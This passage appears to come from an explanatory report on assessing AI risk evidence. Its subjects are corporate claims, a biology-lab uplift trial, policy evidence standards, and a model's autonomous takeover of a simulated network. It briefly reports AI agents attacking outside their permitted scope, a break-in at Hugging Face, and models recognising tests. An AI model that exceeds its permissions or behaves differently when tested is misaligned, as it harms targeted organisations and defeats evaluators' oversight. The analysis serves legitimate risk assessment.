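The denial changes the estimate much less than the admission does, because a denial suits the company whether or not it is true. An admission may bring delays, restrictions and questions from regulators, so few companies would make one falsely. With these numbers, it would take more than three independent denials to offset one admission. Silence hardly changes the estimate, since companies have many ordinary reasons for it.

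But an admission of hacking skill can also be good publicity. If companies whose models lacked the skill claimed it 15% of the time instead of 5%, the ratio for an admission would fall from 6 to 2, and the probability that the model has the skill would fall from 86% to 67%.

An assessor can give more weight to admissions that hurt a company's business. A company that delays a release or turns away customers because of a dangerous skill is more believable than one that mentions the skill in a launch announcement. Admissions of a company's own mistakes also deserve substantial weight, because they don't help it sell its products. A statement that "we cannot rule it out" should get less weight than "we found it".

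### One figure in four reports

Multiplying ratios is valid only if each new piece of evidence adds something to the earlier ones. For two pieces of evidence, A and B:

combined ratio = ratio for A × ratio for B, given A

If B simply copies A, B is equally likely to appear whether the claim is true or false, so its ratio is 1.

Suppose a company publishes a benchmark figure in its system card, and an assessor gives it a likelihood ratio of 2, which raises the assessor's probability from 20% to 33%. A newspaper then quotes the figure, a consultancy puts it in a table, and a leaderboard lists it as the model's official score. An assessor who counts all four as separate evidence will multiply the odds by 2 four times and reach 80%. The probability should stay at 33%, because the three later sources repeat the same result and nobody has run the model again.

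Sources that partly depend on each other are harder to weigh. For example, Epoch AI's index includes METR's time horizons, so agreement between the two is some evidence, but weaker than agreement between unconnected measures. Two outside testers who use the same harness may also share its faults. One way to judge a later source's independence is to ask whether its result would have been different if the earlier source was wrong. A newspaper would have repeated the error, while a tester who reran the model would probably have noticed an invented score but might have missed a faulty question.

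### From capability to risk: a trial in a biology laboratory

A model can have dangerous knowledge without making anyone more dangerous, because people may be unable to use what it tells them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial of whether models help novices in a physical biology laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience took part, most of them undergraduates. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers.

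The participants had 39 sessions of four hours each. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many completed three tasks that together model the core of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a type not known to cause disease. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

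Four of the 77 people with models completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models may have cut the success rate by three-quarters, more than doubled it, or had no effect.

The trial is only weak evidence against the possibility that the models doubled the success rate. Its result is about two and a half times as probable if the models made no difference as if they doubled the rate, using the underlying success rate that best fits the data in each case. Someone who thought these two possibilities equally likely before the trial should still give the doubling a 28% chance. The evidence against a tripling is stronger, because the result is about seven times as probable if the models made no difference as if they tripled the rate.

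The interval is wide because very few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggested a modest benefit. The group with models had a higher success rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In growing cells, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other. A gap that large in the models' favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that models made success 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues added that analysis after low completion rates weakened the planned ones, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

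The trial's records also suggest why strong benchmark scores did not lead to more successes. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Four in ten of the participants who had access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing cell culture might have helped the model diagnose the problem. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model.

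Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, and people are getting more practice at using them. The best models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in the trial's last weeks. GPT-6 Astra is 17 points above GPT-5 on Epoch's index. The trial also did not test experienced biologists, who might benefit much more from a model. On the other hand, the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, so even those who finished had not shown that they could make a dangerous virus alone.

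The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the board that authorised publication. Hong and colleagues registered the main measure in advance, so they had little room to choose a flattering one later. Their result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not greatly increase what novices could do in a laboratory, but weak evidence that those models had no effect. It provides very little evidence about the models of late 2026.

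Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The trial does not show that this was a mistake, because the right decision also depends on how much harm a wrong decision would cause.

### How sure does a decision-maker need to be?

The rule for precautionary safeguards, that the probability of harm times its size should exceed the cost of preventing it, can also be written as a threshold for the probability, p. If C is the cost of acting and M is the extra loss from failing to act on a real danger, the harm prevented is C + M, so the rule becomes:

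act if p > C / (C + M)

Suppose that an AI-assisted attack on a group of hospitals would cost them £100 million, and that urgent security work would cost £10 million and prevent it. Doing the work wastes £10 million if no attack comes, and skipping it leaves the hospitals £90 million worse off if one does. The work is therefore worth paying for if the probability of an attack is above 10 / (10 + 90), or 10%.

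The p in this rule is the probability of an attack, which is lower than the probability that a model could carry one out. Suppose that if the model has the skill, there is a one-in-four chance that someone will use it against these hospitals, and that no attack will happen otherwise. With the invented probabilities from before:

- After the independent test alone, the chance of an attack is 12.5%, so the hospitals should pay for the work.
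- If the company also admits the skill, the chance is about 21%, and the case for the work is stronger.
- If the company denies it, the chance is 9.4%, just below the threshold.

The last result is too close to be decisive. If the chance that someone uses the skill were 27% instead of 25%, the hospitals should do the work despite the denial. They would do better to spend a little on more evidence than to treat 9.4% as safe.

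A more drastic measure needs a higher probability of attack to justify it. If disconnecting the hospitals from the internet cost £60 million and also prevented the attack, the threshold would be 60 / (60 + 40), or 60%. Disconnection would not be worthwhile even if the model certainly had the skill, because the chance of an attack would still be only 25%.

The threshold falls when a missed danger would be hard to reverse. If the attack would cost £1 billion, the £10 million of security work would be worthwhile at any probability above 1%. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, similarly argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, for instance if a company released a catastrophically dangerous model or if such models came to need much less computing power to train. He recommends acting conservatively now because the point of no return might pass without anyone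 recognising it.

That is a good reason to count lost options as part of the harm from a missed danger. This reasoning can be taken too far, because a large enough M justifies almost any measure on almost any evidence. An assessor should therefore defend the estimate of M as carefully as the estimate of p, and include the lasting harm from unnecessary restrictions in C.

### How much evidence should policy require?

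The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make it impossible to reduce the risk if capabilities jump. The 2026 edition describes the same dilemma and recommends no particular policy. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) discussed the problem for a state working group in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

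In a 2024 essay, Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote and criticise this essay in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They accept that evidence is indispensable but argue that too high a standard makes governments neglect risks that are new or hard to study.

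A record without accidents can be a poor guide to such risks. Casper and colleagues point out that nine successful launches preceded the 1986 Challenger disaster. A space shuttle with a 10% chance of failure on each launch would complete nine launches safely 39% of the time. Casper and colleagues also think the available evidence is biased, because companies choose what to disclose and employ or fund many of the researchers. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used demands for more proof to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the essay's authors had industry ties that it did not disclose. Those ties are a reason to read the essay carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

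Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because process rules produce the missing evidence.

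One objection is that these duties would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this work. Another objection is that the information could lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work.

The decision rule explains much of the disagreement. A ban has a high C, so it is justified only when danger is highly probable, which is the standard Bommasani and his co-authors want. Casper and colleagues want a lower standard, which is enough for a duty to report incidents because its C is low. Supporters of evidence-based policy also accept that industries have used demands for proof as an excuse for delay, and many now want governments to encourage testing before release, require disclosure and protect outside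 researchers. Bommasani and Casper were both in the writing group for the 2026 international report.

Process regulation imposes a small but not negligible burden. Regulators need expert staff, and a small developer may find the paperwork much harder than a large one would. The two sides are still likely to disagree about what should happen when testing is inconclusive. The 2025 international report describes one existing approach in which new evidence of risk triggers specific precautions, and another in which developers must provide evidence of safety before they release a model. An inconclusive test lets the release go ahead under the first approach and stops it under the second, so the choice matters more as models get better at recognising tests.

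California passed SB 53 three months after the working group's report. The law mostly regulates process and does not ban models with alarming assessments.

### What the public evidence supports about GPT-6 Astra

To judge GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability, an assessor first has to trace where each piece of public evidence came from.

| Evidence | Origin | Depends on | Weight as evidence of skill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
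| Success in Zero Energy | AISI | OpenAI for access | High |
| Attacks outside the permitted scope in AISI's September test | AISI | The same evaluator and developer, but a different task | Moderate; it mainly shows what the model will do without permission |
| "Critical" rating | OpenAI | Possibly some outside tests described in its system card | Moderate; an admission that can also be publicity |
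| Sharp improvement, but no success on the hardest challenges | Irregular | OpenAI for access | Moderate, and mixed |
| News reports on Zero Energy | Several outlets | AISI | None beyond AISI's own account |
| Official commentary on Zero Energy | The NCSC | AISI's result, on a network whose design the NCSC had helped to review | Low for skill, higher for what defenders should do |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI's agents | Independent of AISI's tests | Low for this model; it happened before Astra's release |
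| Confidential filings | OpenAI | Unknown | None for the public |

The evidence is close to conclusive for the narrow claim that Astra can take over AISI's simulated network without human help when its safeguards are off. Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, which would happen only 2% of the time if its true success rate were 70%.

A broader claim is that Astra could do the same to a real company's network with similar defences and nobody watching. Besides the router error, Help Net Security lists conditions that may have made the test easier. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it worked badly in the simulation. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. Other conditions made the test harder than a real attack might be. AISI says a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance could improve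 the results, and Engadget quotes AISI as saying that the models' capabilities "likely exceed" what it reported.

Suppose an assessor gives the broader claim prior odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratios, again invented, are 10 for Zero Energy, 2 for OpenAI's rating and 0.8 for Irregular's mixed findings. The rating gets only 2 because it may partly reflect outside tests and because hacking skill attracts some customers. Multiplying the prior odds by all three ratios gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%.

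Counting the same result more than once would raise the estimate much further. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report from cursdeguvernare.ro, says the models' behaviour in Zero Energy supports OpenAI's rating. This is a reasonable reading of AISI's result, but an assessor who has already counted that result should not count the report as further confirmation. Giving a likelihood ratio of 2 to each of four news reports about Zero Energy would raise the estimate from 80% to over 98% without any new evidence.

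Even the 80% would not be the probability of a successful attack, because a real attacker would face obstacles that the test left out, such as getting into the network. Mathur reports that AISI plans to start the next version of the test both outside and inside the network, which should show how large that obstacle is.

Some precautions are worthwhile long before anyone can estimate that risk well. Engadget reports that the NCSC advised organisations to take outdated systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. Repeating a risk analysis costs little and helps against human attackers too, so an organisation doesn't need to be 80% sure about Astra before doing it.

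### Are the numbers just opinions?

The prior odds and most of the ratios are judgements, and another assessor could choose different ones. Casper and colleagues quote the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who reject attempts to estimate the probability of disaster from human-level AI because "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." This objection is strong for events without precedent but weaker for claims that testers can check within months, such as whether a model can break into a certain kind of network.

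There is also limited evidence on how well experts predict such results. AISI expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer than it did. In a forecasting study that accompanied the biology trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% with the internet alone and 27% with models. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%. The experts underestimated AI in the first case and overestimated its effect in the second, so no simple correction would fix their forecasts. These errors are a good reason to use wide ranges in numerical forecasts, but experts who express their judgements in words are equally prone to them.

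Government analysts at the NCSC already tie the terms in their assessments to ranges of probability, with "realistic possibility" meaning roughly 40–50%. A later NCSC assessment uses that term for the chance that critical systems will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences don't keep pace. A reader who took the phrase to mean 5% would badly misunderstand the warning. The range doesn't need to be exact to be useful, since a measure that is justified once the probability reaches 10% would be justified anywhere within it.

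A more serious danger is that assessors will choose ratios to get the answer they want. They can make this harder by writing the ratios down before they see the test results, having a second person set them separately, and publishing both sets. They can also check whether a decision would stay the same with different ratios. For the broader claim about Astra, a sceptic might use ratios of 5, 1.5 and 0.6 and reach 53%, while someone more easily persuaded might use 20, 3 and 1 and reach 94%.

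Those two assessors disagree most about how well Zero Energy represents a real network. More runs of the same test would do little to resolve this, but a test on a network with cloud logins, up-to-date security software and a team of defenders would address it directly.
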